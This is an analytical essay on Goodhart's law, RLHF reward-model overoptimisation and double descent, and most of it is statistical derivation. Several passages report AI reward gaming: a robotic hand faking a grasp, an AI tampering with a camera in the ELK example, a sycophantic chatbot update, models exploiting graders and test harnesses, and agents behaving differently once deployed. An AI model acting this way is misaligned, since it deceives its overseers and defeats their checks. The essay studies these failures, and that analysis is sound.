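# Double descent, benign overfitting and whether simpler objectives are harder to game

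## The idea that simplifying a proxy objective makes it harder to game

A proxy objective is a measurable target that people optimise in place of the goal they care about. Schools, for example, work on test scores because education is hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also lists step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Goodhart's law is that such a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. Overfitting is a similar failure in statistics, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training examples and then predicts badly on new ones. The textbook remedy is a simpler model. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have inferred that simplifying a proxy objective, or penalising its complexity, should likewise make it harder to game.

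Many very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly, including wrong labels, and still predict well, so a smaller model does not always overfit less. Simplifying a proxy objective to make it harder to game also applies a remedy for overfitting to a different kind of failure. An overfitted model makes mistakes on whatever data it happens to receive, whereas an optimiser working on a proxy moves towards the cases where the proxy wrongly gives a high score.

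### A question on a forum

The inference appears in the discussion of a single paper. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) remarked that overfitting can be thought of as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the real objective includes performance on data outside that set. The paper's first author, posting as leogao, summarised it on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter picked up the remark. The commenter observed that training a model on one dataset and deploying it on other data involves one level of proxy, while training a proxy utility function on one dataset, using it to train a model on another and then deploying that model involves two. The commenter then asked whether regularisation might be the general solution to Goodhart's law, conceding a trade-off but suggesting that the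 proxy should perhaps be simpler than the version that best fits its own training data.

The same hope appears in an earlier LessWrong post, *X is not about Y is not about psychology*, which describes regularisation as a drag that keeps an optimiser from overdoing it and expresses a wish for a general theory of "anti-Goodharting" that works equally well.

Even if overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, it doesn't follow that a cure for overfitting will work on other cases. That depends on why the cure works.

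### Why simpler models overfit less

Suppose a model learns the relation between inputs and labels from examples. Its training error is its average error on those examples, and its test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. Statisticians call the expected test error the standard risk. Real data contain label noise, meaning wrong or partly random labels, and a model flexible enough to fit every training example will fit the noise too.

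The classical explanation splits test error into parts. Imagine collecting a new training set many times over, fitting the model each time, and writing down its prediction for one particular input. The average of those predictions may miss the truth, and the size of the miss is the bias. A model too rigid for the relation has a lot of it. The predictions also scatter around their own average, because every training set has different noise in it, and the mean squared scatter is the variance. For squared error the parts add up:

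expected test error = bias² + variance + noise variance

The cross terms drop out because the scatter averages to zero and the noise in a new label is independent of the noise in the training set. No choice of model can remove the last term.

The k-nearest neighbours method illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. It predicts the label at a point by averaging the labels of the k closest training examples. With k = 1, the model reproduces every training label exactly, including the noise, which is called interpolation. Its variance then equals the full noise variance, so even with enough data to make the bias negligible, its test error is about twice the unavoidable minimum. With k = 25, the variance falls to a twenty-fifth of the noise variance, but the bias grows because the model averages over more distant examples, where the true relation may be different. The best k lies between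 the extremes.

Regularisation is any penalty or training choice that favours some solutions over others for reasons other than how well they fit the data. A common version adds the sum of the squared parameters to the quantity that training minimises, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The model then fits its training examples a little worse but depends less on their noise.

Practitioners usually set the strength of a penalty by checking error on held-out data, which is not used in fitting. The commenter's suggestion is standard practice if it means only that a proxy should not fit its training data perfectly. The stronger reading is that one should keep simplifying after held-out error starts to rise. The bias-variance tradeoff does not support this, because by then the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Simplifying further would require a separate argument that the simpler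 proxy has fewer errors an optimiser can exploit, even though it is less accurate on average.

### Reward models and three gaps

In the forum thread, the proxy is itself a neural network. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of training chatbots, begins with people comparing pairs of outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each output by predicting which ones people prefer. The score then serves as the proxy objective for the policy, the model whose behaviour developers want to improve. They can train the policy by reinforcement learning, or leave it unchanged and use best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

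KL divergence measures, in nats, how far either method has moved the policy's output distribution from its starting point. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 4 outputs gives about 0.6 nats and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. Experimenters also need a stand-in for the true goal, called the gold reward, to label the data and score the result. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward, and saw it rise and then fall while the proxy score kept climbing. Optimising past the gold reward's peak is called overoptimisation.

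The person who answered the commenter agreed that the analogy sounded accurate, but counted three gaps in RLHF:

- **Training to deployment.** The reward model, and any policy that comes out of it, becomes less valid on inputs unlike those in training.
- **Data to reward model.** The reward model does not capture the comparisons perfectly.
- **Intent to data.** The comparisons may not reflect what people want. People choose what looks good to them, given what they can observe.

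The case for regularisation is clearest for the gap between data and reward model, because that is where finite, noisy samples cause errors. Regularisation may also help in deployment if the simpler pattern holds more widely. It has no obvious way to narrow the gap between intent and data, since even unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit would not narrow it. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Their own experiments leave this gap out because the gold reward is the goal by definition. In the forum summary, leogao wrote that this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want.

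The respondent in the thread also warned that regularisation, though they thought it probably helps a lot, breaks down if the simplest generalisation of the training data is a bad one, and that some bad generalisations may be simple quite consistently. One of the respondent's examples, the "human simulator", comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a technical report from the Alignment Research Center on getting AI systems to report what they know. In the report, an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge from observations such as camera footage whether the diamond is safe. They could not tell if the system had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. A reward model that learns from their judgements might pick up "the diamond is safe" or "a person watching the footage would think the diamond is safe". Both rules match every label. If the second rule is simpler, a penalty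 on complexity will select it.

Removing errors from the labels does not ensure that a model learns to tell the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* considers a language model whose training answers contain no mistakes. Those answers fit "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner believes" equally well, so which rule the model learns depends on what else the training method favours. It might favour the simpler rule, but it is not clear why that would be telling the truth.

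In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes more sharply between overfitting and overoptimisation. In overfitting, training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the policy really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite right. Lambert adds in *Lecture 9* that the improvement can also show up on the reward model's validation set, and gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good and trial users preferred it, but the company withdrew it within days because it agreed with nearly anything users told it. A smoother reward model would have learned to reward the same behaviour from those ratings. Still, Lambert's distinction is probably too sharp for the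 general case, because the same lecture lists the reward model's overfitting of its own training set as a source of overoptimisation, along with its inability to fit preferences perfectly and excessive training of the policy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and simplicity affects them differently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

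Regressional Goodhart is the nearest relative of overfitting. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic for a normally distributed goal and independent, normally distributed noise. The expected gain in the goal is the gain in the proxy (above its own average) multiplied by

goal variance / (goal variance + noise variance)

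If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Regularisation that reduces the noise raises this fraction, and to that extent the commenter is right. But the fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions more optimisation never lowers the gold reward, although it improves it by less than the proxy suggests. If the gold reward does start to fall, there must be some other cause, such as heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are far more common than exponential decay would allow, or one of the other mechanisms.

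Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant list model simplicity as one cause. They describe models that assume a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and they attribute some failures of this type in machine learning to "overly parsimonious models".

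Suppose the true value of an action is x − x³/100, and all the observations lie between 0 and 2. The cubic term never exceeds 0.08 in that range, so a straight line fits almost perfectly, and a penalty on complexity would delete the cubic term. If an optimiser then increases x, the true value peaks at about 3.8 when x is near 5.8, returns to zero at x = 10 and then goes negative, while the straight-line proxy keeps rising. Keeping the cubic term would have prevented this, provided the data were good enough to estimate it. With noisy labels, the fitted coefficient could easily have the wrong sign, and the richer proxy would then be worse to optimise than the straight line.

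Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to explain most of the downturn in their experiments. They give the example that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores without limit.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. A simple reward model may well rely on length, since length is easy to compute and predicts quality in ordinary data.

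Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant use the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The bounty was about as simple as an objective can be. Gao and colleagues thought their models, all from the GPT-3 family, were too weak for adversarial strategies, and cautioned that their results might not extend to stronger models. Training has since come closer to the adversarial case, as Lambert reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

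### Ten points and three models

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, developed the analogy with overfitting at greater length in a 2022 essay. He began with what he called the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that if people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the goal ends up worse rather than just ceasing to improve. He treated overfitting as the well-studied instance of this and asked which of its remedies might work in schools, markets and courts. One was regularisation, which he took to include almost anything that adds friction, such as a small charge on every email or a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files. He also suggested injecting noise, such as by giving quizzes on unannounced dates, and stopping the optimisation early.

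His toy experiment illustrates why "simpler is safer" fails as a general rule. He fitted three models to the same 10 data points, each with one input and one output. The model with 4 parameters could not pass through all the points and drew a smooth curve near them. The model with 10 parameters had just enough freedom to pass through every point, but only by swinging to extreme values in between. The model with 10,000 parameters also passed through every point, yet stayed smooth.

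With ten data points, the interpolation threshold is ten parameters, the smallest model size at which an exact fit is possible. In double descent, test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy data exactly with little or no harm to its average test error.

The largest model does well because 10,000 parameters allow infinitely many exact fits, some of which are smooth. Theorists often study the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. Such a model is complex by parameter count but simple by parameter size. Conversely, a sine wave has only two adjustable parameters, height and frequency, but can pass through or near a great many points if it oscillates fast enough. Advice to simplify a proxy therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity to reduce,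 such as the number of parameters or their size.

Sohl-Dickstein drew two opposite remedies from the experiment: restrict capacity until the system is too weak to overfit, or increase it until doing well on the proxy no longer requires extreme behaviour elsewhere. His example of restriction outside machine learning was campaign finance limits. His example of increasing capacity was a society that abolishes all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else, which he said he would consider a dystopia. He wrote that increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals is a terrible way to fix them.

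The proxy in this experiment, the fit to the 10 points, is the same in all three cases. Sohl-Dickstein varied the model being optimised, so his curves are evidence about how large a model should be when it learns from a fixed set of examples. They don't show whether a simpler objective would have been safer to optimise.

### Errors that something is looking for

A test set is a passive sample of whatever inputs came up, so a model that errs on one input in ten thousand will look excellent on it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) describes optimisation, by contrast, as running a search process that yields a sequence of candidate policies.

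A reward model might be accurate except on one output in 10,000, to which it gives an absurdly high score. This flaw would barely affect its average error, and a single draw from the policy would hit such an output 0.01% of the time. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 would draw at least one about 63% of the time, and would then return a faulty output because it has the highest score.

Adversarial risk is a model's average error when an attacker can move each new input a small distance to the point where the error is largest. It describes a proxy objective under optimisation better than standard risk does, but the match is loose. Optimisation can move a policy far from its starting outputs, and it moves the policy towards outputs that score highly, which are not necessarily the ones the reward model gets most wrong.

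A commenter on *X is not about Y is not about psychology* argued that regularisation works because a simple function can fit only the most prominent patterns in the data, which are also the most likely to hold elsewhere. Goodhart's law, the commenter said, comes from agents whose goals differ from the designer's, and simplifying the objective would not stop them and might even make it easier to exploit.

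The respondent answered this objection by saying that regularisation does not depend on prominent patterns. Choosing the option with the best score from a small set usually gives a good result. As the set grows, the top score rises but becomes less trustworthy, so it makes sense to penalise each option according to how far one had to widen the set to reach it. Similarly, job applicants' qualifications on paper become a worse guide the more widely an employer advertises the post. The respondent granted that other things matter too, such as whether applicants know the criteria. The respondent also granted that in a powerful enough learning system, the options may themselves be agents that can score well in training and behave differently once they notice that the context has changed.

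I find it hard to see this as a full answer to the objection.

It supports limiting how widely the optimiser searches, but the objection was about simplifying the measure. An optimiser that can search as widely as before may find a simple measure's errors quickly, because they are regular. For example, a reward for length has the same flaw on every prompt.

### What gets simplified

"Simplify the objective" can refer to changes in different parts of a system, and the statistical argument does not cover them equally.

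Developers can simplify a learned reward model by using fewer parameters, penalizing large parameter values or training it for less time. The forum commenter had this kind of simplification in mind, and the bias–variance account applies to it because the reward model is a statistical estimate from noisy comparisons. But the account only predicts accuracy on outputs like those in the comparisons, and training will move the policy away from such outputs if others score higher.

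When a programmer specifies points for a game-playing agent, or a manager writes a bonus formula, nobody estimates the rule from a sample, so it has no sampling noise to overfit. Removing a term from the rule removes something its author once thought worth rewarding or punishing. Cutting the term could still be wise, since every extra term is one more thing to exploit, but the argument for doing so has to be about incentives. The discussion of job applicants in *X is not about Y is not about psychology* supports both sides. Vague criteria let applicants pick whatever evidence makes them look best, which favours a short, explicit rule, but criteria that everyone knows are easier to game than private ones.

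Developers can also leave the objective as it is and restrict the policy, by penalising its KL divergence from the starting model, stopping training early or keeping n small in best-of-n. The reward model's errors all remain, but the policy reaches fewer of them. It also reaches fewer real improvements, and at n = 1 there is neither gaming nor improvement. Of all these changes, restricting the policy is the closest match to ordinary regularisation. In ordinary training, the proxy is the score on the training set, and regularisation penalises the model being selected without changing the training set. The counterpart of that model in RLHF is the policy, whereas the commenter proposed simplifying the reward model.

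## Linear regression with more parameters than data points

Before asking whether a simpler reward model is harder to game, it helps to know whether a simpler model is more accurate. For linear regression, that question has an exact answer, which is short enough to check by hand and describes the whole double-descent curve.

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results, so it has one parameter per feature. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the n training examples. If the number of features, p, is below n, normally only one set of weights achieves this. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets fit every example exactly. The minimum-norm solution is a natural choice among them because training often ends there. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues,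 2019) notes that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, converges to this solution if all the weights start at zero.

### A peak with a long history

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "double descent". One of its experiments was in effect a linear regression, because it turned each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits into N random wave-like features and fitted only the weights on those features. While N was small, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below the lowest point of the U. The size of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000.

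Their explanation, which fits Sohl-Dickstein's toy example, is that a larger model has smoother exact fits to choose from. When they fitted 10 points with 4,000 random features instead of 40, a scaled measure of weight size fell from about 695 to about 159. They call choosing the smoothest exact fit a form of Occam's razor.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and two co-authors found it in minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Opper and colleagues proved a version of it in 1990, and Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000. Skurichina and Duin also found that adding random features to a model at the threshold could improve it. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most statisticians missed the peak because they worked with a small, fixed set of features or routinely regularised, and either practice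 tends to hide it.

### The error on each side of the threshold

Hastie and colleagues calculate the curve for the case where every example has p independent features with mean zero and variance one. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s². Write r² for the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal, and g for p/n. The excess error is the expected squared error on a fresh input, minus the noise variance that no model can remove. As n and p grow with their ratio fixed, it approaches:

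- for g < 1: s² g/(1 − g)
- for g > 1: r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)

Below the threshold, all the error is variance. There is no bias because the model has every feature it needs and enough data to estimate each weight. When g is small, the variance is roughly s²p/n, so each parameter adds about s²/n. As p approaches n, the factor 1/(1 − g) grows, and each additional parameter adds more variance.

Above the threshold, n examples can determine the weights in only n of the p directions in feature space. The minimum-norm solution puts zero weight on the remaining directions. The n directions are random, so they capture a fraction n/p of the signal on average, and the bias is the lost remainder, r²(1 − 1/g). The variance is s²/(g − 1), which falls as p grows because the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights.

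With r² = 5 and s² = 1, always predicting zero gives an excess error of 5. Least squares has an excess error of 1 at g = 0.5 and 9 at g = 0.9, and the error grows without limit as g approaches 1. At g = 1.1 it is 10.5, nearly all of it variance. It falls to a minimum of about 3.47 near g = 1.8. At g = 2 it is 3.5, of which 2.5 is bias, and it continues to rise towards 5 as g grows, because a model with far too few examples per feature predicts values close to zero. Between g = 0.83 and g = 1.25, the regression does worse than always predicting zero. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, the minimum-norm solution never does better than always predicting zero.

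These values are limits for large samples, but the formula is also close for moderate ones. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives exact results for normally distributed features. With 200 examples and 180 features, the exact excess error is 9.5, compared with the limit of 9. The exact excess error is infinite whenever p is within one of n.

Only the ratio g matters, so the same figures apply when the model's size is fixed and the amount of data changes. Collecting about 80% more examples lowers g from 2 to 1.1 and triples the error.

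### Why the error explodes at the threshold

Suppose two training inputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The true weights are 1 and 1, so the true labels are 2 and 2.1, but noise raises the second label to 2.2. The only weights that fit both labels are 0 and 2. On a fresh input (1, −1), the true value is 0 but the model predicts −2, an error 20 times as large as the 0.1 error in the label. This happens because the training inputs differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so that feature's weight must be 2 to produce the 0.2 gap between the labels.

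Now suppose we add a third feature that has nothing to do with the label and is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. The minimum-norm fit has weights of about 1.00, 1.05 and −0.05. It still reproduces the wrong label exactly, but on the input (1, −1, 0) it predicts about −0.05. The useless feature helps because the two examples no longer look alike, so a small change in the weights is enough to fit the noise. I chose the numbers to make the effect large, but Skurichina and Duin's random features could improve a model in the same way.

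The same thing happens with many features. Training inputs vary more in some directions of feature space than in others. The singular directions of the data matrix are perpendicular to each other, and least squares estimates the weight in each one with variance s²/q, where q is the sum of the squares of the inputs' components along that direction. When p is close to n, some directions have a q close to zero, and these directions produce almost all of the error.

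*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a feature never raises the smallest singular value (the square root of the smallest q) while p is below n, and never lowers the smallest of the n singular values past the threshold. Directions in which the inputs do not vary have zero weight, so they add bias but no variance.

### A tuned penalty removes the peak

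Ridge regression adds a penalty to the mean squared training error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. For the setting above, Hastie and colleagues find that the best λ is g s²/r², so the penalty should be stronger when the labels are noisier or there are more features per example. With a = 1 − g + λ, the excess error at the best λ is:

s² (√(a² + 4gλ) − a) / (2λ)

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) derive the same penalty for finite samples. They write it as p s²/r² because they add it to the total squared error instead of the mean. For r² = 5 and s² = 1, the two methods compare as follows.

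| g = p/n | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1 | unbounded | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The best penalty removes the peak. In the analysis by Nakkiran and colleagues, each direction then contributes s²/(q + p s²/r²) to the error instead of s²/q. Suppose there are 100 examples and 100 features, and one direction has q = 0.04. Without a penalty, that direction alone contributes 25, five times the entire signal. With the best penalty it contributes 0.05, about the same as the error from setting its weight to zero. The contribution of a direction that the data cover well, with q = 100, only falls from 0.010 to 0.008.

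Nobody knows r² and s² in advance, but Hastie and colleagues show that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty as good as one chosen by knowing them, in the large-sample limit. This method predicts each example from a model fitted to all the others.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that more data never increases the expected error of ridge regression with the best penalty if the features are independent, normally distributed and of equal scale. They also construct a contrived counterexample to show that this isn't true for all data. It has two features, one of which is rare and comes with very noisy labels. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises slightly, from under 8.157 with one example to over 8.179 with two.

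For normally distributed features of unequal scale, they conjectured but did not prove that more data never increases test error when the penalty is tuned. In one of their simulations, 15 of 30 features had ten times the variance of the others, and the test error of unpenalised regression peaked near 15 examples and again near 30. Tuning the penalty removed both peaks. The tuning is essential because *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that with a fixed penalty, error can still rise and fall as the ratio of features to examples changes.

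With the best penalty, the error in the table rises steadily with g, so in this setting a larger model is never better. This is because r² stays fixed as p grows, so each new feature spreads the same signal over more weights and gives the model no new information. The second descent only reverses a rise in error that a penalty would have prevented. For average error, the forum commenter was right to want to regularise, but the useful step is to tune a penalty on the size of the weights. Cutting the number of parameters from 2n to 1.1n without a penalty would triple the model's error.

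### When the second descent wins

In the digit experiment, the largest models beat the best small one. This can happen when the extra features carry signal that the small model lacks.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu analyse a model fitted to a random subset of 100 relevant features, using 40 examples. The signal strength is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. Their formula gives a test error, including the noise, of 1.04 with no features and 1.72 with 20. The error is infinite near 40 features, then falls to 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest on the curve.

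A small model that lacks a feature loses that feature's signal. The feature's effect on the training labels also acts as extra noise, which the variance term magnifies. Adding features beyond the threshold reduces both problems while the variance is falling anyway.

The result depends on adding features without regard to their importance. The same paper also considers a "prescient" modeller who knows which features matter most and adds them in that order. If the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the paper's formula gives a test error of about 0.12 for the best 14 features, against 0.67 for all 100. A small model is far better here, provided the modeller knows which features to include. The paper suggests that this situation is more typical of science, where researchers choose their variables carefully, than of machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually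 weak.

Tuning a penalty also changes which model size does best. Hastie and colleagues study a version in which the share of the signal that the model misses shrinks as features are added. For r² = 5, s² = 1 and a missing share of (1 + g)^−1.5, the minimum-norm solution has its lowest error, 4.3, at about g = 3.5, compared with 4.9 for the best model below the threshold. Ridge regression with the best penalty has its lowest error, 3.7, close to g = 1, the size at which the unpenalised model does worst.

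In some cases, larger models keep doing better even when the penalty is tuned. In another of Hastie and colleagues' models, a few hidden variables determine the label, and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. More features average out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling as p grows. For very large p, the best penalty shrinks to zero because the noise in the features has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Real data often have a few underlying causes and many correlated measurements, so I expect this model to be a better guide to them than the one with independent features.

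*Double Descent* (2024), a paper on linear models with more parameters than the data can determine, argues that the phenomenon is "really about under fitting, rather than over fitting". In its example, adding cubic terms makes the predictions worse because they contribute nothing useful, while adding fourth-degree terms improves the predictions because they capture part of the true relationship. This explains why the second descent can end at a lower error than the first, but not why error descends again at all. In the table above, the unpenalised error falls from 10.5 to 3.5 even though there is no additional signal for the larger model to capture.

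### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) challenge the way researchers draw these curves. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on regression, decision trees and boosting (a method that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors). They argue that the horizontal axis in each experiment combines two ways of adding parameters, and that the second descent begins where the experiment switches from one to the other.

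Decision trees are the clearest example. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training label in each leaf. The original experiment added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further. After that, the only way to add parameters was to average several fully grown trees, and test error began to fall again.

Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately on 10,000 digit images. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves made the error either fall and then rise, or fall and level off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees reduced the error and never raised it. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees when the first tree had 50, 100 or 200 leaves. The peak therefore depends on when the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and exact fitting does not cause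 the second descent.

The switch is harder to see in regression, where the number of features seems to be the only thing to vary. They prove that for p > n the minimum-norm solution is identical to ordinary least squares on n composite features, which are built from the p original ones without using the labels. The number of fitted weights therefore stops growing at n, and further features only improve the composites.

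To compare models on a single scale, they count effective parameters. All the methods in their study predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where the weights w depend on the input. Their definition is:

effective parameters = n × the average, over a set of inputs, of (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If the w's are fixed and the labels contain independent noise of variance s², the prediction has variance s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), so the effective number of parameters measures how much label noise gets into the predictions. For k-nearest neighbours, it equals n/k. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 for k = 1 and 400 for k = 25.

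The effective parameter count depends on the inputs at which it is measured. Past the threshold, a linear regression's prediction at a training input puts all its weight on that input's own label, so the count there is always n, the number of data points. On fresh inputs it can be much lower. This may also help explain why statisticians missed the second descent. Much of the older theory measured error at the training inputs with newly drawn noise, and by that measure all interpolating models have the same error.

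When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective parameters on fresh inputs, the double-descent curves folded back into U-shapes. The regression formula shows why. Let e be the number of effective parameters on fresh inputs divided by n. Above the threshold e = 1/(g − 1), and the excess error becomes:

r²/(1 + e) + s² e

This is the textbook trade-off, in which bias falls and variance rises as effective complexity grows. Making the model larger lowers e, so increasing the parameter count moves the model backwards along the U-shaped curve.

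Part of this agreement follows from the definition, because a count based on the noise in predictions necessarily tracks variance. The count also doesn't determine how accurate a model is. The regression has n effective parameters at both g = 0.5 and g = 2, but the excess errors are 1 and 3.5, since only the larger model has bias. Knowing a model's design isn't enough to calculate the count, which also depends on the training data and on the inputs where it is measured. Those inputs don't need labels, though. Curth and colleagues report anecdotal evidence from boosting that the count can help to choose between models that all fit their training data perfectly. They deliberately left out deep neural networks, where researchers still disagree about which models count as simple.

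## Double descent in neural networks and the dispute over which networks are simple

A short formula gives the whole double-descent curve for linear regression, but nobody has found one for deep neural networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still calls a complete theory elusive. Most of the evidence on deep networks comes from training networks of many sizes and plotting their test error.

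### Width, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, ran the first broad set of such experiments on modern networks. They trained two kinds of image classifier, a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) and the standard 18-layer ResNet18, and transformers that translated sentences. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. To add label noise, they gave between 5% and 20% of the training images a random wrong label, which stayed the same throughout training.

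They first varied the width of each layer, up to the standard ResNet18 width of 64, and trained every ResNet for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. With 15% label noise, test error fell as the networks grew, rose to a peak at the width where they could only just fit the training labels, and then fell again up to the full width. Networks beyond the peak fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. The peak moved to wider networks when more label noise, more images, or randomly cropped and mirrored copies made the training set harder to fit.

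Training time had a similar effect. A wide ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again if training continued. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum. A medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, had a U-shaped error curve and did best if training stopped early. In small networks, the error kept falling.

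The third variable was the amount of data. More examples lower the error curve but also move its peak towards larger models. For some transformers the second effect was stronger, so their test loss was higher after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. For CNNs of certain widths, training on four times as many images made no difference to the error. Extra examples can also make a regression model worse by bringing it back to the threshold.

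Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error, on average. Unlike a parameter count, this measure depends on the training time and the labels, so it can cover all three experiments. They conjecture that increasing it lowers test error except when it is close to the actual number of training examples. The conjecture is imprecise, because they count a training error of 10% as "nearly zero" by rule of thumb and cannot predict how wide the range of exceptions will be.

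Their explanation is the one that works for regression. A network at the threshold has effectively only one exact fit, while a larger one has many, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, finds a good one. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the paper, adds that nobody yet understands why SGD finds a good fit.

### Clean labels and early stopping

Without label noise, the peak is much smaller and sometimes disappears. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off near the threshold. CNNs trained on the same images with SGD had no peak, but CNNs trained with Adam, another common training method, did. On CIFAR-100, both ResNets and CNNs had a peak without added noise, and so did the translation transformers. As training went on, test error peaked only when Nakkiran and colleagues had added label noise.

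They regard label noise as a stand-in for difficulty. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to represent, they would be perfectly predictable in principle but would still act as noise for the network. This fits the regression results, in which the effect of a missing feature acts as extra noise.

Early stopping, which halts training once error on held-out data stops improving, removes most of these effects because a network that stops before it fits its training set never reaches the threshold. With the best stopping time, Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt, and the peak over width survived only for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. A penalty on the weights helps only if it is tuned. When Nakkiran and colleagues held the network fixed and gradually weakened the penalty, test error again fell, rose and fell.

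### Language models and the threshold

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is an edge case that practitioners rarely meet. Following Curth and colleagues, they say it appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters. They also say it should disappear with suitable regularisation. They note that it is generally absent from the published scaling curves of language models and vision transformers, which they suggest may be due to explicit and implicit regularisation.

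The reason is simpler for language models. The standard recipe uses about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter and goes through the text once. A model with so few parameters relative to its data doesn't come close to fitting it exactly, so these scaling curves stop well short of the interpolation threshold. They support the claim that double descent is rare in practice, but they don't show what happens beyond the threshold.

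But developers are running short of good text, and reusing text brings a model closer to fitting it exactly. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose and did not fall again. Training loss was still dropping, so the models had not yet fit the text exactly. Averaging the outputs of four models reduced the rise and gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of a single model of twice the width, for the same compute.

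Their theory explains why averaging helps. It considers a simplified model exactly at the threshold, with no label noise. The variance between separately initialised models grows roughly as the square root of training time, and averaging E models divides this variance by E. The error that the models share stays bounded however long training lasts.

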